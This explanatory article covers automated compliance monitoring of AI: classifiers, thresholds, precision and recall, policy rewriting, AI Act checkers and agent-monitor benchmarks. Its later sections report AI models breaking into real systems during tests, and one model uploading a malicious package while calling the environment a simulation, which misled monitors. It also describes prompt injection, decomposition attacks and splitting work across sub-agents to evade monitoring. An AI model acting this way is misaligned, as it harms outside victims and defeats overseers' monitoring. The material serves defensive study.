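# Automated monitoring of AI use for policy violations: false alarms, gaming and audit

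## What automated compliance monitoring of AI is

Automated compliance monitoring of AI is the use of software to check whether people and organisations follow written rules when they use, build or sell artificial intelligence. The software, called a monitor, examines AI use and scores or flags possible violations of a policy. The policy is the written rule being enforced, which may be an AI provider's usage policy, an organisation's internal rule or a law. A flag marks a message, session or account as a possible violation, and a person often has to determine whether it is one.

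Companies automate this work because of its volume. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its monitors must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*.

### What monitors read

Most monitoring starts with prompts (what the user types) and outputs (what the model answers). A classifier, a model trained or prompted to sort content into categories such as permitted and forbidden, gives each text a score. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each for one type of harm. Uploaded images also go through hash matching, in which software reduces each file to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. This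 method finds only images that someone has already identified. Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for uncatalogued images produced 2,018.

Providers also monitor whole accounts, because some violations show up only across many messages. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern. Anthropic's software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated propaganda campaign whose posts would pass review on their own.

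Monitoring also covers the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. The user may not be at fault for these actions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop.

A monitor can also grade a company's documentation against the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to document how they built and tested them. This kind of monitoring evaluates only the company's description of its system, without examining the system itself.

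### Who monitors whom

An AI provider monitors the people and businesses that use its models. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the usual methods: classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists, user reports and human review.

Many businesses use a model through a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power and sells access to other firms' models. The host also monitors use. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud division checks use against its own rules and those of the model's provider. One prompt can therefore fall under two policies. Microsoft checks traffic to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud against a Microsoft code of conduct.

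Business customers monitor their own staff and users. Microsoft gives customers a list of users who show a pattern of abuse, based on the user details that customers send with each request. Anthropic advises businesses to store an identifier with every call to the model so that they can trace a violation to a person. Businesses have a motive to do this because Anthropic can cut off their access over breaches of its terms.

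The provider and the customer can also share the work of monitoring. Because sophisticated misuse may spread over many sessions and accounts, Anthropic began keeping traffic for 30 days with its Fable 5 model. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found that hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which Anthropic's software searches the traffic, the data can stay in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer's staff review the flags to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. AWS has also moved to keeping some models' traffic for up to 30 days, but customers eligible for Anthropic's scheme are exempt until the end of 2026. OpenAI previewed a similar arrangement in August 2026, but in its version OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, without the content, and can use this information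 to decide on enforcement. A customer who wants to contest the decision can hand over the material.

Regulators monitor the companies that build or deploy AI. In early December 2026, the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and three other firms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal probes could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Euronews covered the matter under the headline *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

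A provider monitoring its users holds the evidence because it runs the service. It can search traffic or shut an account itself, unless it has agreed to limits like those above. A regulator monitoring a provider mostly has to ask the company for evidence. The provider enforces one set of rules on its users while a public authority enforces another on the provider.

### Harmful use and plain rule-breaking

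Many violations harm nobody. Anthropic bans accounts for repeatedly breaching its usage policy, which covers areas such as child safety and cybersecurity, but also for being opened from a location it does not serve. OpenAI warns users about phishing and spam, but also about sharing API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a model. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans does not separate these grounds, so it cannot be treated as a count of dangerous users. Conversely, some harmful uses break no written rule, and a monitor built to enforce the rules will miss them.

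The two kinds of violation also differ in how hard they are to detect. Software finds an account from an unsupported country by comparing a record with a list, but it has to infer intent from text to distinguish a chemistry student's question about explosives from an attacker's.

### One request, from rule to audit

In a hypothetical case, a provider's usage policy forbids using the model to write messages that impersonate a real organisation to obtain passwords. A hospital employee asks for an email, signed by the hospital's IT desk, that urges staff to confirm their passwords on a linked page. The provider's classifier scores the request 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor flags any request that scores at or above a threshold, which the provider has set at 0.80, so it flags this one.

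A reviewer opens the conversation, finds a request for forty variants of the email with no stated purpose, and suspends the account. The employee appeals, and the hospital's management explains in an attached letter that the emails are for a security drill and that staff who click will see a training video. The rule never covered the request, because nobody meant to obtain a password, so a second reviewer restores the account. After a dozen similar appeals, the policy team rewrites the rule to explicitly allow such drills if the organisation registers them first, and engineers change the classifier's instructions to match.

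Some months later, an auditor draws a random sample of conversations, asks specialists to judge them afresh, and compares their judgments with the monitor's. The sample has to include conversations the monitor didn't flag, because a real phisher who has learned to mention a drill would be among them.

Companies follow this outline with variations. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flags in context because automated signals can miss intent. They dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. AWS does not use a human reader. When its software finds a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer who does not answer or will not comply. Anthropic can step in earlier, during the conversation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce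 spam or malware, software adds instructions to the model's system prompt, the standing directions that steer its answers.

### Counting right and wrong flags

The hospital email was a false positive, a flag on permitted use. A false negative, or miss, is a violation that the monitor does not flag. Counting either one requires reference labels, which are judgments that the people counting treat as correct. Suppose 1,000 uses have reference labels, and 20 of them are labeled as violations.

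| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Permitted uses | 24 (false positives) | 956 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all use that violates the policy: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of violations that the monitor flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
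- The false-positive rate is the share of permitted uses that it flags: 24 of 980, or about 2.4%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real violations: 16 of 40, or 40%.

The false-positive rate is the share of permitted uses that the monitor flags, but people often mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong. In this table, the monitor wrongly flags 24 uses, which are 2.4% of all permitted uses and 60% of all flags. A buyer who hears "2% false positives" from a vendor should ask what the vendor divided by.

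Changing the threshold moves uses between the columns. At 0.90, the hospital email would not have been flagged, but neither would any real phishing message scoring between 0.80 and 0.90. The threshold does not affect a use's row, which depends on the rule and on whoever supplied the reference labels.

Published figures are seldom enough to fill in such a table. Anthropic reports 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026, so roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. The precision of its bans cannot be calculated from that rate, because appeals came to only about 3.5% of bans and the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. The figures also cannot be used to estimate recall, since nobody appeals a violation that the monitor missed.

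### Where the idea comes from

Banks ran this kind of chain long before AI providers did. Their software screens payments for signs of financial crime, staff investigate the alerts, and the bank reports suspicious cases to the authorities. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that financial-crime compliance costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada. AI providers took hash matching, user reports and much of the appeals procedure from content moderation, the policing of what users post on websites. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, already describes thresholds that trigger automated action and staff who decide edge cases and audit the classifiers. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, also covers some features of the Claude.ai chatbot, although Anthropic's *EU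 Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the official reporting templates do not always suit such a service.

A newer idea is that AI can cheaply take over the compliance work of regulated companies. The law professor Paul Ohm makes the boldest forecast in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), predicting that costs will fall so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm argues that compliance is simpler and more routine than other legal work, and that the AI Act mostly demands documents, summaries and assessments, which language models produce well. O'Keefe and Frazier (January 2026) call the general hypothesis "automated compliance". They expect future AI systems to run safety tests, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They also propose laws that would take effect only once AI can do most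 of the compliance work.

O’Keefe and Frazier disagree with Ohm about how much compliance cost will remain. Ohm allows for the expense of running the AI agents, for duties that require human interaction (such as board scrutiny and public consultation) and for ambiguous rules, but expects these costs to be small. O’Keefe and Frazier expect them to be larger. Some safety testing needs human testers, data centres need physical guards, and software cannot shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a developer distributes a model. Companies also lose whatever they would have earned by putting their resources to better use. O’Keefe and Frazier also object that costs have not reached zero yet, so the forecast does not settle whether to regulate now.

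This dispute is partly about definitions. Ohm uses "compliance burden" to mean the work of complying, from paperwork to expert judgment, and excludes the changes in conduct that a law requires. A six-month wait is a change in conduct, so it cannot count against Ohm's forecast, however much it costs. O'Keefe and Frazier include the expense of re-engineering a product. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the office work will still need a person, which neither paper measures.

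In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 tools meant to tell companies where they stand under the Act. They found the tools fit only for early orientation and warned of a "false sense of compliance". But the 48 compliance reports they analysed all came from scripted questionnaires that used no AI, so the study is stronger evidence against current products than against Ohm.

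*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 120 model-written excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Three legal experts graded each excerpt from 1 to 5 for probable compliance with one article of the Act, and ten language models then did the same. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, graded within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini graded 54% of the excerpts more leniently than the median and under 2% more strictly, so a monitor that graded this way would miss violations. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less lenient, but its grades matched the experts' less well overall.

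The experts agreed only moderately with each other. For one credit-scoring system, three lawyers gave grades of 1, 5 and 5. Ohm concedes that ambiguous rules will be hard to automate, and when lawyers disagree this much, a model has no agreed answer to reproduce.

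## Turning a written policy into something a machine can check

A policy team can remove some of the disagreement between judges before it trains or prompts a model, by rewriting the rule until people who apply it separately reach the same verdict.

A policy might say, "Users must not use the model to help attack computer systems." Suppose a user asks for a script that tests 300 internet addresses for a login flaw that a software maker announced two days ago. A hospital's security staff would want this script to find which of their own machines need repair, but a thief would want it to find victims.

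### From one sentence to labelled cases

The team first splits the sentence into conditions that someone could confirm from the conversation alone. "Attack" and "help" are too loose for that, and nobody can observe the user's intention. The team might settle on two conditions: the user asks for working code or commands that would probe, break into or disable a system, and the conversation indicates that the system's owner has not agreed. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a small model that sorts content under any written policy. Their own policies exclude any criterion that requires guessing an author's intentions or checking whether a claim is true.

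A rule that checks for visible signs instead of intention misses a thief who says nothing about the owner. The team could instead require users to state that they have permission. That would catch the silent thief, but it would also flag every security engineer who forgot to mention having permission, and a thief who lies would still pass. Whoever is responsible for the policy has to choose between these approaches and should write the choice into the rule.

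The team then lists exceptions and writes borderline examples with verdicts. In the format that Chakrabarti and colleagues use, the rule might read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | Requests for working code or commands that probe, break into or disable a computer system without its owner's agreement |
| Violations | The user says the target belongs to someone else, or asks how to keep the owner from noticing |
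| Exceptions | Explaining a published flaw, writing a repair, testing a practice machine |
| Borderline, permitted | A scan of 300 addresses, with no word on who owns them |
| Borderline, violation | The same scan, after the user has called the address list "leaked" |

Several people now label the same cases without conferring. Suppose two reviewers read 200 requests. Both mark 12 as violations and 172 as permitted, and they split on the other 16, eight each way. They agree on 92% of the requests, which sounds good. But each of them marked 10% as violations, and two people handing out verdicts at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts what chance would produce:

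kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Another measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with one reviewer's labels taken as correct. It ignores the cases that both reviewers permitted. Precision and recall are both 12 out of 20 here, so F1 is 0.60. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept revising each policy until F1 passed 0.9. This rule is well below that, and the team can use the 16 cases where the reviewers disagreed to see where to rewrite it.

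Labelling by hand is slow, so Chakrabarti and colleagues used models to find ambiguous wording, a method they call binocular labeling. A language model reworded the draft policy without changing its meaning. An automated tool then sorted the same texts under each version, and people reviewed only the texts on which the two verdicts differed. This saves a great deal of work, but it mainly tests whether the tool applies both wordings the same way. If the tool makes the same mistake under both, the verdicts agree on a wrong label, so a careful team also checks some of the texts on which the verdicts agree.

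### Patterns, classifiers and models that read the policy

The simplest monitor matches fixed patterns, such as the name of a tool or the format of an address. When the policy changes, an engineer edits a line. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts what AI agents may pass to their tools. In one example, a pattern admits any email address at the organisation's own domain, so nobody has to list every employee. Patterns work for rules about format, but a pattern that matches the name of a scanning tool would flag the hospital's use of it as well as the thief's.

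A trained classifier can weigh context, but it isn't given the policy text. It infers the line between allowed and prohibited use from thousands of labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. To add an exception for practice machines, a team has to collect examples, label them and retrain the model. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) says this usually takes weeks in systems that handle images as well as text. But classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI reports that those trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform its own policy-reading model.

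A general model can instead be given the policy text along with the content to be checked. Changing the policy then only requires editing the text, and organisations can share policies in that form. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of safety policies written as prompts. Such a model needs more computing to run. In some of OpenAI's launches up to October 2025, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing. The company limits this by using small classifiers to select the content that needs a closer reading.

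Editing a written policy changes a monitor's verdicts only if the model follows the edit. *LPG* (2026) reports a test in which researchers deleted from each policy the rule that a text violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply user-written policies, switched in only 36%, probably because it had learned what forbidden text tends to look like and relied on that. To discourage this shortcut, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their model on the same text with opposite labels under strict and lenient policies, so that it could not choose the right label without using the policy. Their model scored an F1 of 0.91 on hate speech, against 0.87 for the much larger GPT-4o, but only 0.73 on harassment.

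Models have more trouble with exceptions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave 15 models policies of roughly 20 rules each and asked which rules a conversation had violated. GPT-5.5, the best of them and since superseded, named the exact set in 54.0% of cases. Its score fell to 35.3% when the policies contained exceptions and conditional rules, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote them in fictional concepts. This measure is strict because one wrong rule makes the whole answer wrong, and a monitor that only has to detect some violation would do better. On a different test set, a model described in *AdaGuard* (2026) judged 88.4% of cases correctly under policies of 51 to 100 rules and named the exact rules in 77.2%. The drop caused by exceptions is still a concern for the hacking rule, which depends heavily on its exceptions to separate defenders from attackers.

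Models that read a policy can also be inconsistent. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, warn that repeated runs of one prompt on the same borderline post may give different verdicts. They store the policy as a library of 40,000 decided cases. Software finds the 16 cases most similar to a new post and decides the verdict by a vote among those that are similar enough. If none is, the post goes to a person. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases instead of changing the models. Relabelling can still be a lot of work. One policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 social media posts in the test set that Lu and colleagues built.

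### How wording changed the results for coding agents

In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) measured how much a rule's wording matters. Beno works for Agent Approve, whose product checks each action a coding agent proposes, such as deleting a file, and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The main comparison covers 23 models and 23 deny rules, which by default block an action or ask the user about it. Most of the models are decision models, which return a probability for each rule without writing text.

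Each model judged the same 1,108 proposed actions under two versions of the rules. In the short version, each rule was one sentence, for example that the action discards uncommitted changes to code. The long version added examples that match the rule and examples that do not, such as a dry run, which previews a deletion without carrying it out. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the additions without access to the test cases. The threshold stayed at 0.5 throughout. Besides recall and the false-positive rate, Beno measured unnecessary interruptions, the share of 252 harmless actions that triggered at least one rule.

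The long version raised recall on all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and lowered the false-positive rate on 21. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Recall, short to long | False-positive rate | Unnecessary interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% to 98.2% | 2.49% to 0.83% | 30.6% to 4.8% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 89.3% to 98.6% | 1.15% to 0.53% | 11.5% to 6.3% |
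| Clef Flash | 54.0% to 80.1% | 0.46% to 0.70% | 12.3% to 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69.5% to 92.5% | 0.97% to 1.24% | 11.9% to 16.3% |

Jev's false-positive rate was 2.49% per rule, but 23 rules check every action, so with the short rules it interrupted almost a third of harmless actions. Anyone running many rules at once should therefore count false alarms per action as well as per rule. They should also work on the wording of the rules before adjusting the threshold. Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other, while the table shows that better wording reduced both on most models.

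Beno replaced the command names in the examples with general descriptions to test whether the examples worked only by giving the models names to match. Recall changed by at most half a point on the ten strongest models tested, but fell by 2 to 10 points on six weaker ones. For strong models, then, the examples helped by showing where the boundary lies. The examples also raised recall on 22 of the 23 models in 16 scenarios written later.

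Part of the gain comes from how the actions were labelled. The reference labels followed a rulebook with boundaries that the short rules left out, so some of the "misses" were defensible narrower readings, and the long version partly gave the models the graders' own standard. The figures mainly show how much performance drops when the real definition stays in a staff manual and the monitor gets one line of it, and are weaker evidence about the models' judgment. The actions were synthetic. GPT-6 wrote and labelled them, Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled them with 99.9% agreement, and people reviewed only part of the material. Beno excluded from the scores the few labels that nobody could settle from the action alone, such as whether a code repository belongs to the user's project. The scan of 300 addresses is one such case.

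### Making legal duties checkable

Much of the EU's AI Act concerns how a company works, including how it manages risk, selects data and keeps logs. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose software that would check such duties continuously. One component, the Inspector, would take in everything relevant to the law, including training data, human oversight, measured accuracy and intended use. It would have to identify which provision was breached and where, for instance in a dataset with too many errors, because a score alone doesn't show what to fix. A second component, the Mechanic, would filter the data or retrain the model, and the Inspector would check again until it found no breach.

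The proposal describes a design, and there is no working system yet. Marino and Lane would test one on snapshots of complete AI systems that experts had labelled. They most want to avoid passing a system that breaks the law, which they call a false positive because their Inspector looks for compliance. For a monitor that looks for violations, the same error is a false negative, so anyone comparing vendors' figures should check which convention applies. They also concede that real ambiguities in the law would threaten the whole approach, and that critics see no agreed way to measure some of the things the Act regulates, such as bias.

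*ContextLens* (2026) uses a narrower method that splits the law into questions, much as a policy team splits a rule. A language model answers the questions about a case, and fixed rules combine the answers into a verdict under the AI Act or the EU's data protection law. For the AI Act, the rules form a flowchart in which each answer leads to another question or to an outcome with the relevant articles quoted. A reviewer can trace a wrong verdict to a particular answer, but one early mistake can send the case down the wrong branch.

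Automated checking works best for deciding which category a system belongs to. Of the 12 compliance checkers that Tao and colleagues examined, 10 covered the EU AI Act's prohibited practices and 10 covered its high-risk classification. Only four or five covered each of the duties in Articles 9 to 15, such as data governance and record-keeping, which depend on evidence from inside the company. On average, 65% of the sentences in the checkers' reports contained hedging words like "may". Some of this caution is justified, but the reports often didn't specify which missing fact would resolve the uncertainty.

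The test by Marino and colleagues on 120 documents is still the best evidence on agreement with lawyers. Their legal experts agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, a measure that resembles kappa but can handle more than two labellers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a weighted kappa of 0.863 against the experts' median grade, and o3 mini, the weakest of the ten models, reached 0.624. Gemini's higher figure does not mean that it outdid the lawyers, because the two statistics differ and a median of three grades smooths out individual quirks, which makes it easier to match than any single lawyer's grades. Much of the experts' disagreement was about strictness. Two of the six leaned consistently in opposite directions, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them.

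*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight newer assistants on 110 questions about the Act, rather than on judging documents. Each answer was graded against a short list of required points. The best assistant met every point on about 90% of the questions. The assistants most often failed a question about whether software that merely removes duplicate records for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. The graders wanted a clear "no", but the assistants tended to say "not necessarily" and failed 45 of 48 gradings. Virgolin and colleagues admit that this criterion may partly reflect the question writer's taste, in which case some of the recorded errors are errors in the reference labels.

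### Gaps and vague words

No list of rules is complete, because its writers can cover only what they have thought of. Abaev and colleagues point out that a hand-written rule for a travel agent's inputs would have to name every destination and landmark. Patterns shorten such lists, but harm can also come from a combination of permitted steps. In one of their examples, an attacker gets an agent to export confidential data to a temporary file and then email the file. Rules that check each step separately would allow both. Policy writers therefore need a way to revise the rules after deployment and a default for cases no rule covers, which may be to allow them, block them or ask a person.

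Vague words cause another kind of error. The two reviewers of the hacking rule each found only 20 violations among the 200 requests, but they disagreed on 16 requests. Any verdict on those 16 contradicts one of the reviewers, so a monitor must get at least 8 requests wrong, averaged over the two reviewers. Changing the monitor's threshold only changes which reviewer it contradicts on those requests. Article 15 of the AI Act, which asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, has the same problem and was among the articles that most divided the experts consulted by Marino and colleagues.

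Missing facts limit a monitor's accuracy in a similar way, even when everyone agrees on the rule. Suppose 100 users send the scan request in identical words, and 90 are defenders and 10 are attackers. A monitor that reads only the text gives all 100 the same score, so any threshold flags either everyone, with 90 false positives, or no one, with 10 misses. More information, such as proof that the user controls the addresses, can help separate the two groups, but rewording the rule cannot.

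A policy team can make a vague rule clearer by defining its terms, but the resulting rule is narrower. Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast a ban on "offensive" content about protected groups with a ban on calls for violence against specific groups, where the policy defines "calls for violence" and lists the groups. Reviewers can apply the second ban consistently, but it permits any insult that doesn't call for violence.

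## Detecting violations: from single messages to whole accounts

When one message does not show whether a use is permitted, a monitor can check more context: the rest of the conversation, the account's other conversations, or other accounts that behave similarly. This takes more resources, so providers run simple checks on all traffic and more intensive checks on a small part of it.

| Layer | Purpose | Main cost | Blind spot |
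|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Recognise known files | Almost nothing per file | Files nobody has catalogued |
| Fast classifiers | Score every message | A small model's reading of all traffic | Harm spread over several messages |
| Slower model review | Sort real violations from false alarms | A large model's reading of each flag | Violations the classifiers let through |
| Session analysis | Find harm that builds up step by step | Rereading a growing conversation | Work divided between sessions |
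| Links across accounts | Find one person behind many accounts | Stored records and lost privacy | People who leave no common trace |
| Human investigation | Establish what happened | Staff time | Cases that no software escalates |

### Known files and single messages

Anthropic matches image hashes, but hash matching cannot recognise new images, so those need a classifier. Anthropic also works with its outside web search provider to act against web addresses that carry illegal or forbidden content.

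According to Anthropic's February 2026 account, its classifiers are Claude models that engineers have either prompted or fine-tuned (trained further on examples). Each classifier has to process all the traffic it covers, which is a reason to keep it small and fast.

A classifier that reads one message at a time has little context for judging it. Suppose a user asks an agent to draft a notice from an IT department, then to open an email account, then to send the notice to a hospital's staff. Each request could pass on its own, but together they could be a phishing campaign or the hospital's own security drill.

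### A closer look at what the first check flags

A larger model can read the flagged material slowly and weigh its context. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures for a two-stage search of this kind on its own test records. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. To look for more cases, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It passed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed such signs to Claude for review. The review found the four incidents again and nothing else as severe. At two minutes per transcript, a person would have needed more than 300,000 hours to do the same review.

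Staging saves money but loses some violations. If the cheap stage forwards 90% of violations to the reviewing model, and that model recognises 95% of those, together they catch 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. A better reviewing model can clear more false alarms, but it cannot catch violations that the cheap stage missed. Anthropic's earlier search, which it reported in July, had this problem. It covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found those in August while collecting records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. One contained a break-in from January.

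The text under review can also mislead the reviewing model. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents afterwards. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly describing the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning. Monitors that read this reasoning accepted the claim and would have missed the incident, though they caught the others. The cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic analysed in depth, including this one. The company ran these tests on cases it already understood, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases.

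Some actions can't be undone, so they can't wait for a second review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that responds automatically when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Separate monitors that check finished transcripts found configuration errors that models had used, though none of these errors had led to outside systems being compromised.

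### Rereading a whole session

A session monitor rereads the conversation as it grows, so it can connect a harmless-looking request with earlier ones. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the cost of a language-model monitor as, in effect:

cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written × samples)

The number of samples is how many answers the monitor gives before software averages them into one score. In a conversation of 30 messages with 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 6,000 tokens. One that rereads everything after each new message reads 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 93,000 tokens, more than 15 times as many, and doubling the length of the conversation multiplies that total by about four. The runs in which Claude broke into outside systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours.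 A provider can reduce the number of tokens by checking only after the agent's own messages, or by letting the monitor answer without step-by-step reasoning, since such reasoning multiplies the tokens the monitor writes by ten to a hundred.

Another way to limit the reading is to have one model condense a conversation and another judge the result. This can also keep personal details away from staff. Pramod and colleagues tested two versions of this approach. In the first, one model picked out at least five exact quotations relevant to whether the agent was acting suspiciously, and a second model saw only these and the user's opening request. This monitor was among the best they tested. In the second version, one model read the untrusted content and another gave the verdict. About a quarter of the transcripts of permitted multi-step tasks got the highest suspicion score, mostly because the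 first model's summary had primed the second model. A provider that relies on summaries should therefore test them on ordinary traffic and keep a way to consult the original text.

### Across accounts, and on to people

Summaries also make it practical to compare many conversations. Anthropic does this to look for propaganda campaigns whose posts each pass review on their own, but the comparison can't find details that the summaries left out. Monitors can also link accounts through records such as payment cards, devices and near-identical prompts. Linked accounts may belong to one person, or to a family or an office, so a link justifies a closer look but proves little by itself. This method also requires stored records, and many business customers object to even 30 days of storage.

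AI agents can divide work in the same way. Pramod and colleagues describe an orchestrating agent that hands each step to a different sub-agent, so that no sub-agent's transcript shows the harmful goal. They suggest monitoring the orchestrator, whose transcript contains every step. This works only if whoever runs the monitor also controls the orchestrator. If a person splits a task between two providers, neither provider has the full record.

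Investigators can ask the customer for an explanation, compare an account with outside evidence or call a possible victim. Their work is slow, and their first conclusion can be wrong. On July 30 Anthropic reported that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. This explanation relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. By September staff had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence and found that Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking even when the signs of a real network were clearer. The company withdrew its earlier explanation and called the reasoning biased. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

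### A benchmark that scores the timing of a flag

Most tests of monitors measure only whether a violation gets flagged. Pramod and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared in October 2026, also measured whether the flag came at a useful moment. They built 6,219 transcripts of agents at work, covering two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, somebody else plants an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user.

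| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Split requests, about half harmful and half permitted | 1,165 |
| Harmful split requests with innocent ones mixed in | 582 |
| Split requests that the agent eventually refuses | 1,644 |
| Injections, of which the agent obeys 1,881 and refuses 947 | 2,828 |

The starting requests came from earlier test sets. Gemma 4, an open Google model, wrote the agent's replies and most of its tools' results, so no real system was involved.

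The benchmark defines a harm window for each harmful transcript. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects passwords from the replies, logs in to the company's portal, and emails stolen financial data to the attacker, as instructed, at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 14 counts as early because nobody has received the draft yet, while a first flag at message 71 is too late to stop anything.

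Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor set-ups: 14 prompted ones, the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 with two different policy lists, and another safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. They measured how well each separated harmful from permitted transcripts by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what coin flips would achieve. For recall and timely flags they allowed only thresholds with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. These are four of the set-ups, all running on Gemma 4:

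| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: AUC | Recall | Timely | Injection: AUC | Recall | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; the intent of all tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | none | none |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
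| Selected quotations; the agent's behaviour | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged intent was the best at telling harmful split requests from permitted ones, but it was little better than chance on injections. The design of the test accounts for much of this. In the permitted injection transcripts, the planted instruction is present, but the agent refuses it and finishes the user's task. Both harmful and permitted transcripts therefore contain hostile text, which a monitor that judges the whole conversation takes into account. At every threshold that flagged anything, the intent monitor flagged at least 63% of the permitted injection transcripts, so none of those thresholds met the 10% limit on false alarms.

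Asking about the agent's latest action removes the confusion, because the action is what differs. This lowered the whole-conversation monitor's AUC on split requests by only 0.008. In a second comparison, Pramod and colleagues took a monitor that read only user messages and tool results, showed it the agent's replies too, and asked about the agent's action. Its AUC on injections rose from 0.511 to 0.852, but its AUC on split requests fell further than in the first comparison, from 0.945 to 0.911.

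Model size also matters for running this layer cheaply. Both whole-conversation monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split requests even with a 2-billion-parameter model, but the action-judging monitor's AUC on injections fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest.

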